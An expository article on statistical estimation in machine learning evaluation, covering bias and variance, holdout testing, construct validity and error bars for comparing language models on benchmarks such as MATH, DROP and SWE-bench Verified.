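# Statistical estimation and inference in machine learning evaluation

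## What statistics asks of an estimate and what a benchmark provides

Statistical estimation uses a limited set of observations to work out an unknown quantity and to measure how far off the answer may be. Testing a machine learning model, a program that learns its task from examples, is a case of it. The test yields a score, such as the share of images the model labels correctly, which people take as evidence of how the model would do on all images of that kind. Statisticians judge such an inference by the estimate's bias, its variance and its behaviour as the sample grows. Machine learning researchers mostly judge a model by its rank on a benchmark, a shared test with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule. Both fields use the same mathematics of averages, but they disagree about what justifies trusting a method and how far a score applies beyond the test.

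### The vocabulary of estimation

The *estimand*, θ, is the quantity the evaluators want to know. The *estimator* is the rule that turns observed results into a guess at the estimand, called the estimate, θ̂. The most common estimator in machine learning is the average score. A different set of questions would have produced a different average, so an estimator has a distribution of possible results, and statisticians judge it by that distribution. He and Wang (2021), in *Comments on "Two Cultures"*, list the classical criteria: bias, variance, mean squared error and coverage for estimates, and validity and power for tests.

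*Bias* is the average gap between an estimator and its estimand over repeated samples, E[θ̂] − θ, where E stands for the average over all the samples that chance could have produced. The word has nothing to do here with social prejudice. *Variance*, E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²], measures how much the estimate would scatter if the evaluators repeated the evaluation. *Mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the estimand, and it combines the two:

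E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = bias² + variance

This holds because the error θ̂ − θ is the sum of a scatter part, θ̂ − E[θ̂], and a fixed part, E[θ̂] − θ. Squaring the sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the scatter part does.

The *standard error* of an estimate is the square root of its variance, so it is in the units of the score. For the average of n independent marks with standard deviation σ, it equals σ/√n. If each mark is either right or wrong and the true accuracy is p, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. In practice σ is unknown, but we can estimate it from the observed marks. Efron and Gong (1983) consider it crucial for applications that the same data give both the average and a measure of its accuracy.

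An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to its estimand as the sample grows without limit. Such results are *asymptotic*, meaning they hold in the limit of large samples and only approximately at any finite size. The most useful is the *central limit theorem*. If n independent marks come from one distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ², and X̄ is their average, then the distribution of √n(X̄ − μ)/σ approaches the standard normal as n grows, whatever distribution the marks come from. Statisticians call an estimator that behaves this way *asymptotically normal*.

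That theorem justifies the usual 95% *confidence interval*, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning methods, explains the 95% with a thought experiment. If we drew a very large number of samples from the population and computed the interval for each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that actually contain it. Coverage can fall well below 95% on small tests, because the normal approximation fails there, and on tests of any size if the estimate is biased.

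In a *hypothesis test*, the analyst assumes a hypothesis, for example that a model's accuracy is exactly 75%, and rejects it if results at least as extreme as those observed would then occur less than 5% of the time. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If the model's accuracy is really 80%, a test with 100 questions has only about a 19% chance of rejecting the 75% hypothesis, while a test with 1,000 questions has about a 97% chance. A finding of "no significant difference" from 100 questions is therefore very weak evidence that there is no difference.

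Most estimators lack a standard error formula as simple as the average's. For a median or a model's place in a ranking, analysts use the *bootstrap*. They draw n marks at random from the n observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and recompute the estimate. They repeat this a thousand or more times and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. The bootstrap accounts for variation from random sampling but not for errors in the marks themselves, since every resample is drawn from the same faulty marks.

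### A grader that is five points off

If a model with a true accuracy of 80% takes a 100-question test, and the grader reports every score five points too high, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points, and the bias is 5 points. The mean squared error is 16 + 25 = 41 squared points, a typical error of 6.4 points. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the mean squared error to 0.16 + 25 = 25.16, a typical error of 5.0 points. The larger test nearly eliminates the sampling error but leaves the bias unchanged. Variance and squared bias are equal at 64 questions, so the grader contributes more error than sampling does on any longer test, including the 100-question one.

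A constant shift is the simplest case, but the arithmetic would be much the same for a grader that accepts a quarter of the wrong answers. Such a grader would also raise the average score to 85%, with a slightly smaller standard error of 3.6 points on 100 questions.

The larger test gives a better estimate but a more misleading confidence interval. With 100 questions, the interval is plus or minus 7.8 points, which is wide enough to include the true value of 80% in about 76% of repetitions. With 10,000 questions, it is plus or minus 0.8 points around an estimate near 85%, so it almost never includes the true value.

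The spread of repeated results does not reveal bias either. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) demonstrates this with estimators of the best performance any classifier could reach on a given problem. Over 100 repetitions, the paper shifted the estimates by six constants from 0 to 0.15. The largest shift was about 120 times the standard deviation of the error estimates, but that standard deviation was 0.001241 at every shift, so a ranking by stability would have rated all six versions equally good.

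### The holdout method

Testing a model on its training examples is a more familiar source of bias than a bad grader. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, observed that the error rate on the fitting data tends to underestimate the true error rate. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains that the standard limit theorems and finite-sample bounds do not hold for an evaluation on training data. The training procedure selected the model because its errors on those data were low, so those errors are no longer a fair sample of its errors in general.

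The remedy is to set some data aside, train on the rest, and score the model only on what it has not seen. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it out as an estimation problem. For a model f, held-out examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a loss ℓ that measures the discrepancy between prediction and label, the estimator is the empirical error and the estimand is the expected error:

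R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)  and  R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

They give three sufficient conditions for reading R̂ as R. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution ("i.i.d."), and there must be enough of them. The first two conditions prevent bias, and the third reduces noise. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a tutorial from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, compares independence to a warranty that lapses if the test data play any part in training. Training here includes tuning hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses by hand.

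In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes two projects from his years as a consultant that illustrate the method. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to predict from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. He trained a decision tree on a random 25,000 of his 30,000 compounds and tested it on the other 5,000, where it was right 95% of the time. The standard error of such a score is about 0.3 points, small enough to ignore. The other project was to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. It used the first five years of data for training and the last two for testing, and the forecasts failed, with too many false alarms. The split by date was the more demanding design because it reproduced the intended use, predicting days that had not happened yet, whereas a random split measures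 how a model does on more data from the same period.

A holdout estimate has both bias and variance. The course slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* describe an experiment that estimated the performance of a learning method trained on 500 examples. Setting some of the 500 aside for testing leaves fewer for training, which produces a worse model and a pessimistic estimate. A small test set leaves enough data to train a good model but makes the score erratic. The mean squared error of the estimate was lowest with about two thirds of the data in the training set.

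Readers often confuse this with another pair of quantities that have the same names. In the theory of learning, bias and variance describe the predictions of an algorithm across different training sets. For a true relation f, noise of variance σ² in the outcomes and a fitted model f̂, the expected squared prediction error at a point x is

σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias in this sense, however many examples it receives. This fault is called *underfitting*. A curve that passes through every training point has high variance, because a new training set would bend it differently. This is called *overfitting*. Neither fault by itself makes an evaluation biased. If an underfitted classifier has a true accuracy of 55%, a sound test with 10,000 fresh questions will return about 55%, give or take half a percentage point. The evaluation of an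 excellent model, on the other hand, is biased if its developers trained it on the test questions. Overfitting does bias the evaluation when someone scores the model on its own training data.

### Theorem or score

One way to support a new method for prediction or estimation is to prove a theorem about how it behaves over repeated samples. In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) counts statisticians' ability to analyse a method and determine how well it is likely to perform as one of the two most fundamental features of statistics.

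Cross-validation, a relative of the holdout method, is an example. The analyst splits the data into k parts, trains k times with a different part held out for testing each time, and averages the errors. Because the training sets overlap, the errors are not independent and the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. *CV Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Mackey, 2021) presents a central limit theorem for this case. The cross-validated error is asymptotically normal around the corresponding true error if the examples are i.i.d., swapping one training example barely changes the losses, and extreme losses are rare enough. Under those conditions, the analyst can justify a confidence interval around the result.

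Some theorems need neither large samples nor a normal curve. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives an example for a language model that should decline to answer when a risk score is high, but on no more than a set share of prompts, say 10%. A developer collects 99 prompts from users, computes the score for the model's response to each, and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest score. If the next prompt comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 10/100. The argument assumes only that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The result is a guarantee about a future prompt, which a test score alone cannot provide.

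Inference from a statistical model depends on the assumption that the model describes how the data were generated. Breiman made the classic attack on this assumption, dividing the users of data into two cultures. Data modellers, who he estimated make up 98% of statisticians, assume that a specified random process generated the data. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for whatever predicts best. Breiman argued that conclusions from a data model are about the model's mechanism and not nature's, and that they may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly. He described a study that regressed faculty salaries on 25 other variables. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, with little thought about whether a linear equation could have produced the data or whether those data could answer the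 question.

Checking the assumptions is only a limited safeguard. Breiman simulated seven-dimensional data with a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and the standard goodness-of-fit tests lacked the power to reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. A model can therefore pass all these tests even when its assumptions are false and the theorems that rely on them do not apply.

His alternative was to measure accuracy on a test set. On a letter-recognition dataset, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. He admitted that no finite-sample theory explained why boosting, another way of combining trees, worked so well, so a researcher who waited for such a theory would have had to do without the method.

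Donoho (2017), in *50 Years of Data Science*, thought that Breiman had left out what made the predictive culture successful, which the linguist Mark Liberman had named the *common task framework*. The framework consists of a public training dataset, competitors who all try to infer a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each rule on hidden test data and reports the score automatically. It grew out of a funding crisis. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs judged that machine translation was full of "glamor and deceit", and US funding for the field collapsed. Research recovered after a team at IBM began to make measurable progress using Canadian parliamentary records in English and French. By the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA had adopted the framework for translation, and later extended it to fingerprints, speaker identification and much else.

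Donoho claims that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. The history fits, but the influence may run partly the other way, since a task whose answers a referee can mark automatically is promising to begin with. He also reports Liberman's observation that progress comes mostly from small steps, and that a gain of 1% can be a reason to celebrate. Detecting such small gains requires large tests. At 80% accuracy, a test needs 6,400 questions to reduce the standard error of a single score to half a percentage point.

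Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, call the logic behind such contests *outcome reasoning*. People believe that an algorithm works because they have watched it score well, without any account of why it should. In *model reasoning*, by contrast, experts inspect how a model links inputs to outputs and debate whether that makes sense. Rodu and Baiocchi liken model reasoning to barter, because each pair of algorithms needs its own slow negotiation, and outcome reasoning to money, because anyone can convert any algorithm into a score. The statistician Andrew Gelman made a similar point in a 2012 blog post, writing that computer scientists can take on new problems whenever they like and value benchmarks for allowing fair comparisons.

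According to Rodu and Baiocchi, a well-run contest justifies the claim that "Algorithm A performs better than Algorithm B on these data sets". It does not support claims about future data. They would accept outcome reasoning in real use if the users can keep measuring predictions against outcomes, can adapt the algorithm quickly enough, can tolerate the errors that accumulate in the meantime, and can accept an algorithm that may contradict their beliefs. Film recommendation generally meets these conditions, but predicting which defendants will reoffend does not, partly because a court that jails everyone with a high score never learns which of those predictions were wrong.

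He and Wang describe CheXNet, a neural network that outperformed radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. A later study found that it generalised badly, partly because it had learned features specific to the hospital site that happened to correlate strongly with the disease. Testing it on more X-rays from the same hospitals would have made the estimate of its score more precise without exposing this problem.

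A benchmark score needs no assumption when it only describes performance on the test, but using it to predict performance elsewhere requires one. Breiman noted that the theory of algorithmic modelling assumes the data are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution. Kass puts this in practical terms, saying that anyone who relies on cross-validation assumes the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data that matter. He finds this reasonable in many technological and business settings and "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones. The same assumption failed for CheXNet, and a proof of asymptotic normality usually rests on it too. Benchmarks avoid the further assumptions about linear equations and bell-shaped errors, which were the larger part of Breiman's complaint.

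### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

How widely a benchmark score applies depends on which estimand the reader has in mind. NIST AI 800-3, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's expected score on a benchmark's fixed questions, from *generalised accuracy*, its expected score on the wider population of questions that the benchmark stands for. If p(q) is the chance that the model answers question q correctly, benchmark accuracy is the average of p(q) over the benchmark's n questions, and generalised accuracy is E[p(q)] over the population.

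Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy need different error bars. Dobriban explains that generative models sample their answers from a probability distribution, so a model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. This variation is *prediction noise*. *Data noise* comes from which questions the benchmark's makers happened to draw. Suppose a model always solves half of the questions and solves each of the others 60% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 80%. On a single run through 100 questions, prediction noise contributes a variance of 0.12/100 and data noise 0.04/100. The standard error is then 3.5 points for benchmark accuracy, which is subject only to prediction noise, and 4 points for generalised accuracy, which is subject to both. Averaging over fifty runs would remove nearly all the prediction noise, but reducing the data noise, 2 points here, would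 require new questions.

Both of these are noise, and more data of the right kind reduces them. Benchmark scores can also be biased. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) distinguishes between the score on a benchmark sample, the average score under the distribution that produced the benchmark, and the score under an ideal target distribution, which is as free as possible of contamination (test questions that appear in a model's training data). Writing more questions in the same way brings the sample score closer to the benchmark average, but it doesn't reduce the bias, which is any difference between the benchmark distribution and the target. Comparisons between models are less affected by this bias than absolute scores are if the bias is similar for every model. On image classification, Freiesleben and Zezulka find good evidence that the ranking of models carries over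 to other datasets even where the accuracies drop sharply.

### Construct validity

An estimate with no bias and no variance may still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is whether a measurement captures the property it is named after. The term comes from psychological testing, which Freiesleben and Zezulka compare to benchmarking. An intelligence test contains items such as number sequences, and inferring intelligence from completing them requires a separate argument, however many sequences the test includes. Inferring that a model classifies images well from its score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, requires the same kind of argument. Of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's best-known contest, 120 are breeds of dog. The contest also counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses, so a model that guessed "miniature schnauzer",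 "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would be marked correct.

Error bars do not cover this kind of mismatch, because a standard error measures distance from the estimand and the mistake is in the choice of estimand. The five-point grader is a different problem. It misreports accuracy, which someone could discover by carefully re-marking a sample of the answers. If a test is called "reasoning" but its questions call for memory, even perfect marking will not reveal the problem.

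A weather forecasting benchmark can be sound in other respects and still not measure how useful the forecasts are. WeatherBench, a shared test for forecasting models, uses a carefully curated global record and adds new evaluation data each year. Freiesleben and Zezulka rate its error estimates and its coverage of the forecasting task highly. Yet its standard metrics often penalise missed storms too lightly, and some of the best-scoring models hedge against uncertainty by producing blurred forecasts at longer horizons. An energy company therefore can't assume that the top-ranked model would be the most useful to it.

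Kass thinks the statistical uncertainty in a scientific study is typically smaller than the total unquantified uncertainty, in which he includes bias. He advises following the example of Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace, who in 1964 used word counts to determine who wrote the disputed Federalist papers. They found overwhelming odds in favour of James Madison for most of the papers, and then tried to find flaws in their result. They looked for single words with too much influence, compared simpler methods, examined later writings by the same authors, and spent two pages on the possibility of fraud.

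## Two language models compared on the same questions

The most common claim in language model evaluation is that one model beats another by a few points on a set of questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how such a claim can be wrong. Galleon leads by 65.5% to 63.0% on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought leads by 86.7% to 83.6% on HumanEval, which has 164 Python programming tasks, and by 78.0% to 75.3% on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller's analysis supports only Galleon's lead, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks.

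Most of the error in comparing two models is sampling noise, which evaluators can reduce by asking more questions or collecting more answers. Some of it is bias, which arises when the two models run under different settings, or under settings that nobody will use in practice.

### The error bar on one score

Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a large, unseen population of similar questions. The score on question i then has two parts:

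sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the chance deviation of one attempt from xᵢ, with mean zero. If the questions are drawn independently, the standard error of the mean score is √(Var(s)/n), which is about 0.7 points for each model on MATH.

The variance of the mean splits along the same line:

Var(s)/n = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²])/n

where σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ. Var(x) is the data noise, since it depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. E[σᵢ²] is the prediction noise. An evaluator who collects K answers to each question and averages them divides the prediction noise by K and leaves the data noise alone.

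Sampling several answers per question reduces the variance of the average score by an amount that depends on how the chance of a right answer varies across questions. In Miller's example, that chance, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is x(1 − x), which averages 1/6. With one answer per question, the total variance per question is therefore 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Two answers reduce it to 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, a cut of one third, and four reduce it to 1/8, a cut of one half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the 1/12 remains. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance of the average score, so extra answers are mainly useful when no more questions are available.

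On multiple-choice tests where the model answers immediately, the evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct letter as the score, which eliminates the prediction noise. This doesn't work for models that write out their reasoning first, because their answer depends on which reasoning they happen to produce.

Treating four answers to each of 1,000 questions as 4,000 independent results is also a mistake. In the example above, it would give a standard error of 0.8 points, when the correct figure is 1.1.

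### Why a lower temperature is a poor remedy

A language model's *temperature* controls how randomly it chooses each next word. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely word. Miller advises against using temperature 0 to remove prediction noise unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting.

Suppose the questions are true or false, with the chance of a right answer again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is the same as for one sampled answer at the ordinary temperature. The evaluator also can no longer reduce the noise by averaging repeated answers to the same question.

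If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, lowering the temperature to 0 also introduces bias. The model's accuracy is 67% at its ordinary temperature but 75% at temperature 0, because three quarters of the questions have a chance above one half. The temperature 0 result therefore overestimates accuracy in ordinary use by 8 points, and a larger question set won't reduce that bias.

Real models can shift by more than this, and in the other direction. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored practically the same at the two temperatures they tried for it.

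Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs repeatable. Hardware rounding and the way servers group requests are enough to change an occasional word, and in a long task one changed word can lead to a different solution. For Qwen3-32B in one setup, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points when the temperature was lowered to 0.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula √(Var(s)/n) assumes independent questions, and many benchmarks violate this by design. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it, so the tenth question on a passage adds less information than the first. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*:

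SE² = Var(s)/n + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group, and s̄ is the overall average. When a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products cancel and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. If they are identical, each group counts as a single observation.

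On results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points for DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 for MGSM. It made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test, where the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 give about as much as 700. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave confidence intervals for reading tests without this correction, and Miller thinks they are probably too narrow.

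Clustering does not bias the average score, but it makes the naive 95% interval's actual coverage fall below 95%. Adding more questions about the same passages would lower the coverage further.

### The paired comparison

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²) when the models answered different questions. When they answered the same questions, this formula usually overstates the error, because a set of questions that happens to be hard lowers both scores and barely changes the difference between them.

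The remedy is to subtract the scores question by question and compute the standard error of the differences. Its square is

Var(s_A − s_B)/n = (Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B))/n

The covariance between the two models' scores is positive when they tend to succeed on the same questions. The randomness in one model's answer is independent of the randomness in the other's, so Cov(s_A, s_B) = Cov(x_A, x_B), where x_A and x_B are the models' average scores on each question. Pairing therefore removes the data noise that the models share but leaves the prediction noise of both.

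Suppose two models' question-level averages are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator has eliminated prediction noise. The unpaired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 per question. The covariance is 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. Pairing halves the variance, and the only extra step is subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question.

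On MATH, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap between Galleon and Dreadnought from about 1.0 to 0.7 points, and the 95% interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads on HumanEval and MGSM, but both leads are compatible with zero, because HumanEval has only 164 questions and MGSM's ten translations of each problem provide less information than ten separate problems would.

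Miller also turns the calculation around to find how many questions a comparison needs. For a 5% significance level and 80% power to detect a true difference δ, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

where ω² is the data noise that remains after pairing, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction noise. With ω² = 1/12, as in the example above, no prediction noise and a difference of 3 points, the answer is about 730 questions. Miller's own figure is 969, because he puts ω² at 1/9, which does not follow from his formula for the paired variance. The sample-size formula also shows what repeated answers can do for a small test. On 198 questions, with the prediction noise of the earlier example, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.

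### Noise across 100,000 pairs of models

Miller's worked examples use convenient assumptions about difficulty and correlation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these quantities using question-level results for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. Some of the measurements used about 1,000 answers from each model to each question.

The total noise turned out to be easy to predict. For most benchmarks and most pairs of similar ability, the paired standard error of the gap was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score:

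SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Wang explains this with a U-shaped distribution of difficulty, in which a model nearly always solves many of the questions and nearly always fails many others. Under the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution that Wang fits, a model's variance is p(1 − p), half from data noise and half from prediction noise. If two models have the same chance on every question, pairing cancels all the data noise. The variance of the difference between them is then the sum of their prediction noise, p(1 − p)/2 from each model, or p(1 − p) in total.

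HumanEval shows what this is worth in practice. A model that solves half of its 164 tasks has a standard error of 4 points. For an unpaired gap between two such models, it is √2 times larger, so the gap must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing alone lowers the threshold to 8 points. So does averaging many answers without pairing, because each method removes about half of the variance. With both, only the tasks on which the two models really differ contribute any noise, and the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points. (HumanEval is also small enough to raise doubts about the normal approximation itself, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, advise against below a few hundred questions.)

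Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise after pairing, so averaging repeated answers helps more in a comparison than for a single score. One experiment on SWE-bench Verified compared two training runs that began from the same model. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. Pairing gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Also averaging over five successive versions of each model raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

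Multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing are an exception to this pattern, because the noise there is closer to that of two unrelated models. Lowering the temperature on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, changed the balance between the two kinds of noise but not their total, as Miller's first temperature example would suggest. Wang did not apply the correction for clustered questions, so the rule of thumb is too optimistic for a benchmark like DROP.

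A difference between two models can also be certain but unimportant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, where one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers, an evaluator can be sure that the second model is better. But if users can ask each model many times and take the majority answer, both will be right on all 100. Averaging gives a precise estimate of the accuracy of a single attempt, and the evaluator has to decide whether that is the right estimand.

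### Two accuracies and the mixed model

The error bar should include data noise only if the claim extends beyond the benchmark's own questions. This is the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects real comparisons in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). They evaluated 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test).

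According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, the usual interval around a simple average is valid for generalised accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation in difficulty between questions, and a benchmark's questions are fixed. As a result, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

Wang gives a simple example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. The second model is better on these 100 questions, and rerunning both models would give the same scores. But on another 100 questions from the same source, each model's score would typically vary by about 5, so a gap of 2 is no reason to expect the second model to win again.

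Keller and colleagues recommend considering a *generalised linear mixed model*, a kind of regression that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. For right-or-wrong answers, a common form is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b

where p is the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly, a is the model's ability, and b is the easiness of the question, treated as a random draw from a normal distribution. (Item response models of task difficulty are close relatives.) On GPQA Diamond, this method gave nearly the same estimates of generalised accuracy as the averages did, with narrower intervals.

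The gain in precision comes from extra assumptions. The simple average requires only that the questions are independent and that there are enough of them. The mixed model also assumes that the easiness of questions follows the chosen distribution, and that ability and easiness add up on the log-odds scale. In the basic form above, a question that is hard for one language model must be hard for the others too, but one may be weak at chemistry and another at physics. Extra terms can allow for this, but they must have zero mean and be independent of each other (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). NIST points out that the fitted model offers some ways to check these assumptions, though Breiman's experience with goodness-of-fit tests suggests not relying on such checks too heavily.

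A mixed model that omits the question effect can overstate the standard error of the gap between two language models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. A mixed model with a random effect for the subject but none for the individual question gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the gap between two language models. This is about what an unpaired test would give, because the mixed model did not account for the language models answering the same questions. Adding the question effect reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the simple paired calculation. The mixed model for clustered data also assumes that any two questions in a group are equally correlated, an assumption that Miller's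 formula does not make.

When two language models answer the same questions, the mixed model adds little to simply subtracting one model's scores from the other's. It is more useful for finding where the noise comes from. The 22 language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about simple tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Their scores varied more between questions on the table task, and more between repeated answers to the same question on the logic task. The table task would therefore benefit more from additional questions, and the logic task from more answers per question.

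### What published error bars leave out

Many results are published without error bars. Ian Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks included any statistical test. When AI companies do draw error bars, they usually plot one standard error on each side. These bars contain the true value about 68% of the time and are about half as wide as a 95% confidence interval.

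The difference between the two kinds of bar matters most when readers judge a comparison by whether the bars overlap. If two bars of one standard error just touch, the gap is two standard errors of a single score. For an unpaired comparison of equally noisy scores, that is 1.4 standard errors of the gap, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If two 95% intervals just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.6% of the time. Checking for overlap is therefore too lenient a test with standard-error bars and too strict with 95% intervals. Neither kind of bar can show the effect of pairing, because that effect depends on which two models are being compared.

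Labels often don't specify whether error bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Arawjo quotes an example from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Read literally, this label describes a procedure that resamples the answers to each problem but not the problems themselves, so the bars capture only prediction noise.

Intervals based only on reruns have the same gap. To compute one, an evaluator runs the whole benchmark several times and takes the standard deviation of the scores. Wang gives the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench as an example and calls its intervals incorrect. That is a little harsh, since reruns give a valid interval for benchmark accuracy, but they don't give one for generalised accuracy, which is what most readers care about.

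Omitting data noise can make an interval for generalised accuracy much too narrow. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a single combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points between runs, so an interval for its ten-run average based only on reruns would be about plus or minus 0.6 points. But the full variance of one run is p(1 − p)/n, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points. About three quarters of that variance is data noise, which rerunning the same tasks doesn't reveal. An interval for generalised accuracy should be about plus or minus 3.6 points, six times as wide.

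### Settings and scaffolds

All these error bars describe how much the results would vary if someone repeated the evaluation in the same way, but different organisations run it differently. An agent needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes the tools' results back to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

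Scores on simple question sets are less sensitive to the setup. Epoch AI tested the model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributed the same range to the configuration without mentioning this caveat.

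The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short, returned empty responses or rejected requests when they were busy, especially with newly released models. In its test of the hosts, it counted every such failure as a wrong answer. This biases the score downward, and adding questions doesn't remove the bias.

The amount of computer memory available can change a result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six levels of computing resources, with everything else held constant. Under the strictest limits, infrastructure problems caused 5.8% of tasks to fail, often when the system shut down a task that briefly exceeded its memory allowance. With no limits, the share fell to 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

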